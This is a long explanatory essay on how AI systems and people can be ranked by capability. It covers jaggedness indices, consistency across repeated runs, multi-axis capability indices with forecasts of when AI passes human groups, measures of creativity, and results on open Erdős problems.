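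They also prove a limit on how well one number can represent two abilities. If two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, their average correlates with each at √((1 + ρ)/2), and any other weighting represents one of them less well. For ρ = 0.96 the limit is 0.99, so almost nothing is lost. Across the whole leaderboard, mathematics and reasoning about stories correlate at about 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.87. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation is −0.64 and the limit is only 0.42, so a single ranking of those models by both abilities would be a poor guide to either.

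### A jaggedness index

The equal averages of A and B would be less misleading if a second number showed how uneven each profile is. Morris and colleagues propose a *jaggedness index*. They first convert the model's score on each task into a z-score:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. A z-score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Scores beyond a limit, such as 3 or −3, count as the limit, so that one extreme result can't determine the index. The index is 0 if the model has the same z-score on every task, so a very weak model and a very strong one can both be perfectly smooth.

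They illustrate the calculation with two versions of Google's Gemini and two benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | 13.20 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, z-score | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, score | 14.25 | 75% |
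| Gemini 3 Pro, z-score | 2.29 | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the gap between the z-scores. It is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 = 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The standard deviation fell while the average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so the newer model was both better and smoother on these two tests.

This is weak evidence about whether Gemini is becoming smoother in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics (15, a z-score of 2.50), so the gap was likely to shrink as soon as the visual score improved. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of about 0.47, because full marks are further above the human average on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1.

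Adding a third benchmark could reverse the trend. If both models had a z-score of −2 on it, the index would rise from 1.70 to 1.76, even though scores on both original benchmarks had improved.

The indices also depend on which people serve as the human baseline. The people who take AIME are unusually good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices from 1.50 and 0.91 to 2.01 and 1.27. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method and don't endorse these benchmarks. They also call jaggedness an inherently human-centred concept, because a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth.

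An average and an index of unevenness still can't replace a profile. Scores of (8, 2) and (2, 8) on two abilities have the same average and the same unevenness, but a buyer who needs the first ability should prefer (8, 2).

### Generality up to a given difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues measure unevenness without a list of abilities. Their method uses the difficulty of each problem instead. They plot a system's success rate against difficulty and define its *capability* as the area under the curve. They then calculate the *spread*:

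spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the solved problems − capability))

The average in this formula gives equal weight to each level of difficulty, so it doesn't depend on how many problems a test has at each level. *Generality* is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose half of the problems at each difficulty level require the first ability and half require the second, and a system solves a problem if its score on the relevant ability is at least the problem's difficulty. B solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it, so its capability is 5. The average difficulty of the problems it solves is 2.5, its spread is 0, and its generality is infinite.

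A solves every problem up to difficulty 2, half of those between 2 and 8, and none above 8. Its capability is 2 + 3 = 5, the same as B's. The average difficulty of the problems it solves is 3.4, so its spread is √(5 × (6.8 − 5)) = 3. This is also the standard deviation of A's profile of 8 and 2, though the calculation used no information about which ability each problem required.

A system with zero spread solves every problem up to some difficulty and none above it. If all systems were like that, they could be put in a single ranking where each system solves everything the less capable ones solve, and their results would form a perfect Guttman scale. Spread therefore measures how far an individual system departs from that ideal.

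Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues compared people with simple computer programs on the letter series from the C-test. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. The programs solved some hard series of the type they were built for but failed easy series of other types, a pattern that an average score would not have shown.

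But the measure needs a trustworthy scale of difficulty, and a poor scale can make a system look less general than it is. If a model's order of difficulty is consistent but differs from the human order, rating problems by how long they take people will give the model a large spread. In a test of programs that classify flowers, a different program came out as the most general under each of two reasonable definitions of difficulty.

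Spread also can't distinguish specialisation from unreliability. A system that always solves half the kinds of problem and never solves the rest has the same curve as a system that solves every kind half the time. A user could avoid the first system's failures by giving it only the kinds of problem it solves, but this wouldn't work for the second.

### When comparisons go in circles

One way to avoid weights is to rank a system above any other that it beats on most benchmarks, but this can fail to produce any order, as these invented scores show.

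| System | Mathematics | Programming | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose AI system X beats Y in mathematics and writing, Y beats Z in mathematics and programming, and Z beats X in programming and writing. Each system then beats one rival in two of the three subjects and loses to the other in two, so comparing them by number of wins gives no consistent order. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) explains the general point with lengths, where "longer than" always gives a consistent order but "longer more often than" may not.

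Contests between players can form the same kind of cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that games such as Go contain extremely long cycles. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then win or lose on purpose according to a plan agreed in advance. In Go, they can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way before the result is settled, enough for a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

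No sensible player would use most of these strategies. In nine real games, Czarnecki and colleagues found that cycles were most common at middle levels of skill and became rarer among the strongest strategies. A graph with strength as the height and the number of cycles as the width looks like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in real-world chess by counting cycles of three. A single rating such as Elo should therefore predict results better between very strong players than between average ones, because style of play matters more among average players.

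## Comparing humans and AI when both perform inconsistently

Someone can fail a problem they solved yesterday and then solve a harder one. This inconsistency is the basis of a common objection to ranking people and AI on one scale. If a person has no fixed place in the ranking, it seems to make no sense to ask whether an AI system ranks above them.

Human performance can vary in three ways, and only the third is evidence against a single dimension of ability. First, a person's results may vary by chance, as when a good mathematician makes a mistake on an easy sum. Second, people may differ in overall ability, which makes "human level" a range but still allows the individuals within it to be ranked. Third, one person may be consistently better than another at some kinds of problem and consistently worse at others.

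### How often chance reverses the order

Suppose a person solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a harder one 60% of the time, and the attempts are independent.

| | Solves the harder problem | Fails the harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the easy problem | 48% | 32% |
| Fails the easy problem | 12% | 8% |

On about one day in eight, the person fails the easy problem and solves the harder one purely by chance. A perfect Guttman scale allows no such days, so chance alone is enough to rule out an exact ranking. The problems can still be ranked on average, because the person solves only the easy problem 2.7 times as often as they solve only the harder one.

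Repeated trials can separate luck from a real difference. If the person tries ten problems of each kind, they will solve more of the harder ones than the easier ones about 11% of the time. With 100 of each, this will happen less than once in 1,000 tests.

When two test-takers consistently outperform each other on different kinds of problems, that is evidence that ability has more than one dimension. Suppose a person solves 90 of 100 visual puzzles and 30 of 100 chemistry questions, while an AI model solves 40 of the puzzles and 80 of the chemistry questions. Luck can't plausibly explain either gap. If more ability never lowers the chance of success, then giving each test-taker a single ability score can't explain these results.

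Attempts on the same day may not be independent. Suppose the person solves the two problems 95% and 85% of the time on good days, and 65% and 35% on bad days. If half of all days are good, the averages are still 80% and 60%, but reversals fall from 12% to about 8%, because the person is more likely to fail both problems on a bad day. One dimension is still enough to describe this person, whose ability varies along it from day to day.

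### Retesting people

In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave 100 students at a Montreal college the same 30 multiple-choice questions about forces twice within a week, with no teaching on the subject in between. The students changed 31% of their answers, about nine each. Yet their total scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.89, and the average rose only from 46.9% to 48.5%.

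Many of the changes had no effect on the totals, because students switched from one wrong option to another on 13% of all answers. The average student also lost about 2.5 right answers and gained about three, which nearly cancelled out. A student who had answered a question correctly did so again 82% of the time. Davenport found a similar contrast with another mechanics test, which students retook after four weeks. The group results were stable, but students gave the same answer to only about 60% of the questions.

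Chance variation around a single ability would produce this pattern, and would also make high scorers lose fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones. Data from more than 13,000 students who took the Montreal test before and after a physics course show both effects. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) attributes them mainly to properties of the test, not to how much the students had learned.

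Scores on other tests also vary from day to day. In *Developing a psychological test battery to measure cognition in daily life*, daily variation was about 20% to almost 40% of the average score, depending on the task. This variation matters less for a ranking if it is smaller than the differences between people. In *Characterizing Performance on a Suite of English-Language NeuroUX Mobile Cognitive Tests*, 393 American adults took each test five times. For most people, scores varied less across their own attempts than average scores varied between people, but a few people's scores varied widely.

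Some of the variation also follows a pattern. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* distinguishes this structured variation from random fluctuation. If bad days lowered every ability together, a person's daily scores would have a strong general factor, as the scores of different people do. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* by giving 101 young adults nine tasks on each of about 100 days.

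The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. After the researchers removed the effects of practice, speed on a given day had almost no relation to the factor that the memory tasks shared. A person can therefore be unusually good at remembering and unusually slow on the same day, so one dimension can't fully describe how their performance changes from day to day. A ranking based on each person's average over many days can still be valid.

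### Rerunning language models

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can make a model always pick the likeliest word, but small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change the outcome. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four small models this way on school mathematics problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed.

Rewording a question has a larger effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models differently worded versions of the same questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but in the worst cases the models got more than 23% of the questions right in one wording and wrong in another. As with the physics students, the models' total scores were steadier than their individual answers.

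The variation can be much larger on long tasks, where an early difference can lead to a different approach. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several AI agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per try. The table compares its results over five tries with two simple alternatives.

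| | Solved at least once in five tries | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Actual agent | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| If every task had a 34.4% chance of success | 88% | 0.5% |
| If results never varied | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The agent is between the two extremes. Tasks clearly differ in how hard they are for it, but given five tries at each, it would solve about 37% of them on some tries and fail them on others. A search for crossings with only one run per task would find many that were due to chance. Even average scores over all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, so a lead of two or three points in a single run may also be due to chance.

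### Reliability as a second number

Testers can use repeated runs to report reliability alongside average success. The example below uses two invented agents, each tested many times on the same ten tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each task | 100% on seven, 0% on three | 70% on all ten |
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five tries | 70% | 99.8% |
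| Tasks solved all five times | 70% | 17% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called *outcome consistency*. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

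B is the better choice for someone who can check the results and try again. A is better for unsupervised work if the user knows which three tasks to avoid. Hernández-Orallo's measure of spread can't distinguish a specialised system like A from an unreliable one like B, but repeated runs can.

An agent that fails every task also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the figure means little without the success rate. *BrainBench* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting both average accuracy and the share of questions a model answers correctly in all ten runs.

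*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63. The measure also depends on the questions, because a set of equally difficult ones gives a low value even if the agent hasn't changed.

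Researchers disagree about how much reliability improves with capability. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), two models, Luna and Sol, tried to diagnose the fault in each case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, the stronger model. But Sol had mixed results on just 7% to 8% of cases, compared with 32% to 36% for Luna, so its advantage was mainly reliability.

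By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their overall score also covers whether a model copes with rewording and whether its stated confidence matches its results, but outcome consistency alone was still modest in the newest models. The formula may explain part of this, because a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more capable while its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

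People also differ in how consistent they are. *Interindividual Differences in Cognitive Variability Are Ubiquitous and Distinct From Mean Performance* (Judd, Aristodemou and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 7 million response times from 2,608 children on 11 tasks. On every task, some children were reliably more variable than others. But the average correlation between variability on one task and on another was only 0.19, compared with 0.57 for average performance. A single reliability score would therefore describe a child poorly, though the pattern may differ for right and wrong answers.

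*Exploring the relationship between mean performance and within-person variability* found that adults with higher average scores performed more consistently on most tests but less consistently on tests of working memory.

Differences in reliability can prevent a ranking even if the same problems are hard for every system. For example, two AI systems could both have a 50% time horizon of one hour, but success could fall more steeply with task length for one (β = 2 in METR's formula) than for the other (β = 0.5).

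| Human time | Steep system | Shallow system |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 33% |

The steep system is better at short tasks and the shallow one is better at long tasks, and more trials would confirm both differences. One number can't describe these systems, even though neither specialises in a particular kind of work. Also reporting an 80% horizon would show the difference, because it is 30 minutes for the steep system and less than 4 minutes for the shallow one.

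### Human groups on one axis

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used published human scores on the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to add groups of people to its data as if they were AI models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans ranked above both experts and "skilled generalists", such as people who had or were working towards PhDs and answered questions outside their field.

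Missing scores were part of the reason. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense and visual puzzles, which are easy for people but were hard for AI. The index estimates difficulty mainly from AI results, so it rated these people as very capable. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, so they got no credit for easy puzzles they hadn't been given. When the lab added estimates for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

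Even with complete data, a single capability number couldn't show that people do better than an AI model on one test and worse on another. Skilled generalists scored 98% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing gives 25%. Many AI models did worse than people on the puzzles and better on the science questions.

The lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people and kept mainly technical and scientific ones, where difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI match more closely. The remaining benchmarks gave the expected order.

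| Human group | Estimated capability | When the best AI models pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet passed at the time |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The order looks sensible partly because of which benchmarks the lab kept. Most groups also had only two to four scores. The dates apply to technical tests with definite answers, and the lab warns that matching an expert's score doesn't mean a model can do the expert's job.

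### Four axes

A version of the index with four axes followed in September 2026. It restores the human-friendly benchmarks and estimates four abilities for each AI model and each of nine human groups. The expected score on a benchmark is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

- θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities.
- a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's *loadings*, which determine how much each ability counts. They are all positive.
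- b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 with four options.
- σ is the logistic function, as in the one-dimensional index.

Suppose a person has a puzzle ability of 2 and a science ability of −1, while a model has a puzzle ability of 0 and a science ability of 2. A puzzle benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and depends almost entirely on puzzle ability, with a loading of 1. The person scores 88% on it and the model scores 50%. A science benchmark has four options per question, a difficulty of 1 and a loading of 1 on science ability. The person scores 34% on it and the model scores 80%. Using two abilities therefore reproduces the reversal in ranking between the benchmarks, which a single ability score could not do.

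Because all the loadings are positive, a model that leads a human group on all four axes should score higher on every benchmark (dominance). If it leads on some axes and trails on others, either could score higher, depending on the benchmark. The formula also allows a strong ability to make up for a weak one. The developers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure didn't converge.

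Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The average test-taker had about six scores, from which the developers had to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes.

The developers therefore assumed that some human groups are at least as good as others on every axis. For example, experts can't rank below skilled generalists on any axis, and a committee can't rank below its individual members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last, though the data could override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes. The assumed order of human groups is plausible, but the index can't be evidence for it because the order was built in.

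The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-axis version. Its log probability for those scores was about 1,000 higher, with an uncertainty of 33, and the two assumptions account for only about 107 of this. Human groups supplied only about 50 scores, so most of the improvement probably came from predicting AI models' scores, which suggests that AI models also differ from each other in more than one way. But the developers treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. This may exaggerate the benefit of extra axes, because a missing score is easier to predict if the same model's score at another setting is still in the data.

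### Dates for passing each human group

The forecasts are straight-line extensions of each ability's progress over the last year and a half of data. These results come from the six of the ten runs that agreed.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract visual puzzles | about level with skilled generalists | pass domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
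| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | chemistry, biology, advanced mathematics | above every human group | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | long tasks with software | about level with skilled generalists | pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | older reading and general-knowledge tests | not measured | none |

Models passed every human group on the science axis partly because the benchmarks for that axis reward broad recall. On a set of chemistry questions related to hazardous materials, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Broad recall gives the model an advantage over a chemist who knows one branch of the subject well, but the score doesn't show that the model is better at research.

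The forecasts for visual puzzles have a weaker basis because the data include no scores for experts or top performers on any of the three benchmarks that best define this axis. Those groups' positions on the axis come from the assumed order of human groups and from their results on other kinds of test. For the older question-answering tests, nobody had run recent models on the benchmarks that best define that axis.

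The other four runs produced the same axes but placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence. By those placements, AI models will soon pass every human group at agentic work, but the best models still trail the average human at puzzles.

Both solutions fit the scores equally well. How often a fitting procedure finds a solution can depend on where it starts, so the six runs don't mean the dates in the table have a 60% chance of being right. For long tasks with software, the human positions are based on only a handful of measurements. Giving experts and ordinary people the same puzzles and agentic tasks would do more to settle the dates than testing more AI models.

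### How wide is the human range?

If the best humans are only slightly more capable than average ones, AI could pass both at almost the same time. Scott Alexander discussed this possibility in a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. According to Alexander, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people picture a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein as roughly evenly spaced in intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks the difference between the average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore go from average person to Einstein in a day.

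Alexander found this convincing until he saw historical data collected by Katja Grace, who studies AI progress. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs also improved gradually before AlphaGo's large jump. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations can make people's abilities vary widely even though their brains have nearly the same design. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve.

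Another of Alexander's explanations is that the brain evolved for other purposes, so most people use it very inefficiently for chess. He compares this to a child whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, so the child has to build a calculator out of blocks in the game. But brains did evolve for the vision and movement that driving uses, and at the time self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

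Or the range of human ability may be enormous. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI reached 20 after five years and continued at the same rate, it would take another 45 years to reach Einstein's level, more than 37 of them within the human range.

These widths depend on how one measures distance. Alexander cites a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap from chimpanzee to human is larger than the gap from mouse to chimpanzee by subtraction (5 compared with 2), but smaller by ratio (a factor of three compared with five). Without a scale that has meaningful intervals, neither side can show that the human range is wide or narrow.

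The time AI takes to go from average to top human performance doesn't depend on those intervals. On the lab's technical benchmarks, the best models passed the average human in late 2022 and should pass top performers around October 2027. That is about five years, much longer than a day but much shorter than the fifty years chess took. However, the 2027 date is a forecast, and the average humans and top performers took different tests.

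Alexander also suggests that AI may be superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. He was surprised that this would happen so often. The four-axis index fits this suggestion, since its best models score above every human group in science and below the experts at puzzles.

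## Ranking problems that call for creativity

Every measure of difficulty needs a way to tell whether a system has solved the problem. This is easy for a sum and much harder for a short story or a scientific theory, so critics object that a ranking leaves out creative work. The objection combines four claims: creative work has no single correct answer, people often learn how difficult it is only after someone succeeds, the problem may not exist as a stated task until someone thinks of it, and judges disagree about the result.

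These claims need separate answers because few problems have all four features. For example, an unproved mathematical conjecture is a stated task, and a program can check a proof of it, but nobody knows in advance how hard a proof will be to find.

### Many acceptable answers

A problem can have many correct answers and still have a definite difficulty. Mathematicians often find several proofs of one theorem, and a proof checker accepts any of them. No such program exists for short stories, but readers can usually say which of two stories they prefer, even if they can't give either a meaningful mark out of 100. Such preferences are enough to build a scale.

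Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard method in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each work a strength and assumes that

odds that a judge prefers A to B = strength of A / strength of B

Suppose 120 judges compare three stories. Eighty prefer A to B (odds of 2 to 1) and 90 prefer B to C (odds of 3 to 1). If C has a strength of 1, B has 3 and A has 6. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 between A and C, so about 103 of the 120 judges should prefer A. If only 60 do, no set of strengths fits all three results well, perhaps because the judges compare plots in one pair and style in another.

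This method ranks stories. To rank problems, a tester can turn each story into a problem that a system can pass or fail, such as "write a story that readers prefer to C". A system whose stories have a strength of 4 would succeed 80% of the time against C, 57% against B and 40% against A, so beating A is the hardest of the three problems. If we take the logarithms of the strengths, the formula for these success rates is the same as the Rasch model in item response theory.

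The scale depends on who the judges are. Suppose one story is more original and another is better written. If half the judges care only about originality and the other half care only about the writing, the vote is a tie, so the model gives both stories the same strength even though every judge has a clear preference. A separate scale for each group of judges would show these preferences.

### How much judges and measures disagree

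In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compiled a creative and an uncreative set of texts in each of three fields. For fiction, they labelled stories by humans creative and stories by language models uncreative. For practical problems, they contrasted unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional solutions. For research, they compared papers accepted by a machine-learning conference with rejected papers of similar soundness and presentation.

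Graduate students then looked at 30 random pairs from each field and chose the text labelled creative 73% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that means odds of 2.7 to 1, about the same as for a chess player rated 170 points above an opponent. Judgements of creativity are therefore far from random, but one judge's opinion of one pair is weak evidence.

The automatic measures did worse. In each cell below, the first figure is for the set labelled creative.

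| Measure | Stories | Practical problems | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording not found on the web | 0.72, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Improbability of the words | 7.03, 7.36 | 13.98, 14.11 | 8.62, 8.50 |
| Score from a language model | 2.69, 2.02 | 3.02, 2.60 | 2.84, 2.85 |
| Texts with a common sentence pattern | 77%, 97% | 39%, 32% | 55%, 63% |

Higher figures should mean more creativity in the first three rows, and lower figures should mean more creativity in the last. No measure clearly separates the sets in all three fields. For stories, the human set scores as more creative on the web comparison, while the AI set scores as slightly more creative on the improbability of the words. A language model that judged the same text three times gave consistent verdicts in only 40% of cases.

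The labels are also crude. A conference may reject an original paper for other reasons, and a measure could separate the two sets of stories by detecting AI prose without measuring creativity. But the measures would give conflicting results even if every label were wrong.

### Separate scores for quality and novelty

People usually expect a creative idea to be both new and good. Random words, for example, are new but useless. A single score can hide which of the two qualities a system lacks, so *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores quality, novelty and diversity separately. Novelty is how far an answer departs from familiar ones, and diversity is how much a model's answers differ from each other.

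They tested 17 language models on eight tasks, using 17 measures in total. The tasks included finding unusual uses for a bottle, listing ten unrelated nouns, writing stories, programming without common tools such as loops, and solving a mathematics problem differently from the known solutions.

Models that did well on one measure of quality tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of diversity. The novelty measures often correlated weakly or negatively with each other and with the other scores. For example, surprise in short stories had a correlation of −0.25 with finding unfamiliar solutions to programming problems. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty always requires a comparison, and the tasks compare answers with different things, such as existing texts, known solutions or common associations.

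This is good evidence against a single ability called novelty, but weaker evidence that novelty is independent of general capability. Across the 17 models, the published averages for quality and novelty correlate at about 0.88. As with other benchmarks, much of this correlation comes from the gap between large and small models. Among the ten smaller open models, it is only about 0.34.

Human annotators agreed only moderately on most of the subjective measures, with agreement values of 0.40 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Hou and colleagues dropped measures below 0.4, so this range leaves out the most disputed kinds of creativity. They also excluded tasks in scientific discovery and invention, for which they found no reliable way to score answers automatically.

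Comparisons with people show a similar split. In *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people and three OpenAI models for creative uses of a newspaper and a brick. Raters found all three models' ideas more novel than the human ones, but found those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less appropriate. They rated GPT-4o's ideas about as appropriate as the human ones.

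The models also did better than people at finding a word that links three others, such as "cake" for cream, baking and wedding. People did better at creative writing and at picking the most creative of several ideas. Neither the models nor the human participants were better at every task, although all three models are now old and newer ones may have closed the gaps.

### Combining, exploring and transforming ideas

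The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of producing a new idea. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new theorem in an established theory. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that the old rules excluded. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed other geometries.

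The distinction between combination, exploration and transformation doesn't reliably rank problems by difficulty, since some combinations take centuries to find and changing a rule at random is easy. It is more useful for predicting when scoring will fail. Judges can usually assess a combination or an exploration by existing standards. A transformation may break those standards, so judges using a rubric written beforehand could mark the best answer wrong. A ranking made at the time may therefore be badly mistaken, though judges can compare the work again years later.

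### Creativity that isn't on the list

A more radical argument is that broad creativity can't be added to a list of problems as one more task. Developers can train AI to do a task once someone has described it precisely, collected examples and found a way to give clear feedback. That leaves the ability to notice a useful analogy, pick up a knack, or make sense of a confusing situation. People do these things constantly from childhood, but each case is different and most are never stated as problems. On this view, AI could prove famous theorems and still miss many small insights that ordinary people have.

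The argument identifies a real bias, because every benchmark consists of tasks that somebody was able to write down. But the claim is hard to test, because if every success is taken to show that the task didn't need creativity, no result could count against it. One proposed test that avoids this problem is whether AI invents many original and interesting mathematical concepts. Mathematicians state their new ideas explicitly as definitions, so a shortage would be visible.

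People disagree about what counts as creative. GPT-3 once invented an "n-cohesive ring", a new definition in algebra that at least one reader with some knowledge of the field found somewhat interesting. A sceptic can call a single example a fluke. A critic can say that "interesting" is too subjective to show that GPT-3 was creative, and that most people don't invent mathematical concepts either.

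People building a ranking can partly answer the argument by sampling problems from life instead of from benchmarks. Observers could record the small difficulties that come up during a month in a laboratory or workshop, then give them to AI systems without turning them into standard exercises. If systems did much worse on these than on benchmark problems of the same length, that would be evidence of an ability the benchmarks don't measure.

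### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved mathematics is a good test of whether anyone can rate creative problems before they are solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose from 652 open ones as the most difficult and interesting. He required that any solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

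To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An answer can therefore be checked without specifying in advance what it should look like. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All five appear below.

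| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | The solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | elementary |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | elementary, fairly short |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | uses linear algebra |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | "surprisingly short and elegant" |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | the most difficult of the five, in Bloom's opinion |

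Of the other 63 problems, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all, and none of the attempts succeeded. Repeated attempts therefore give a rough order of difficulty for Astra, even though nobody had solved any of these problems before.

Problem 548 shows why such an order is hard to guess. It is a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós that every network with more than a certain number of links contains every tree-shaped network of a given size. Mathematicians proved many special cases. Astra's proof of the full conjecture counts orderings of the network's points in two ways and can be summarized in a paragraph. Either the problem was easier than experts thought, or it needed an idea that was hard to find but simple to state, and we can't tell which from the proof's length.

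The benchmark also measures skill at writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI result whose ordinary proof took 18 pages but whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Problems with elementary solutions may therefore look easier, compared with the others, than they are.

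### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Most results took as much computing power as about three hours of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service.

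These claims have different levels of support. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported, and revised 14 others. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), 300 of 719 manuscripts had Lean proofs of their main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 of the 372 problems, possibly because several manuscripts can concern the same problem. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, and Leech and colleagues add that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that these statements matched the original problems.

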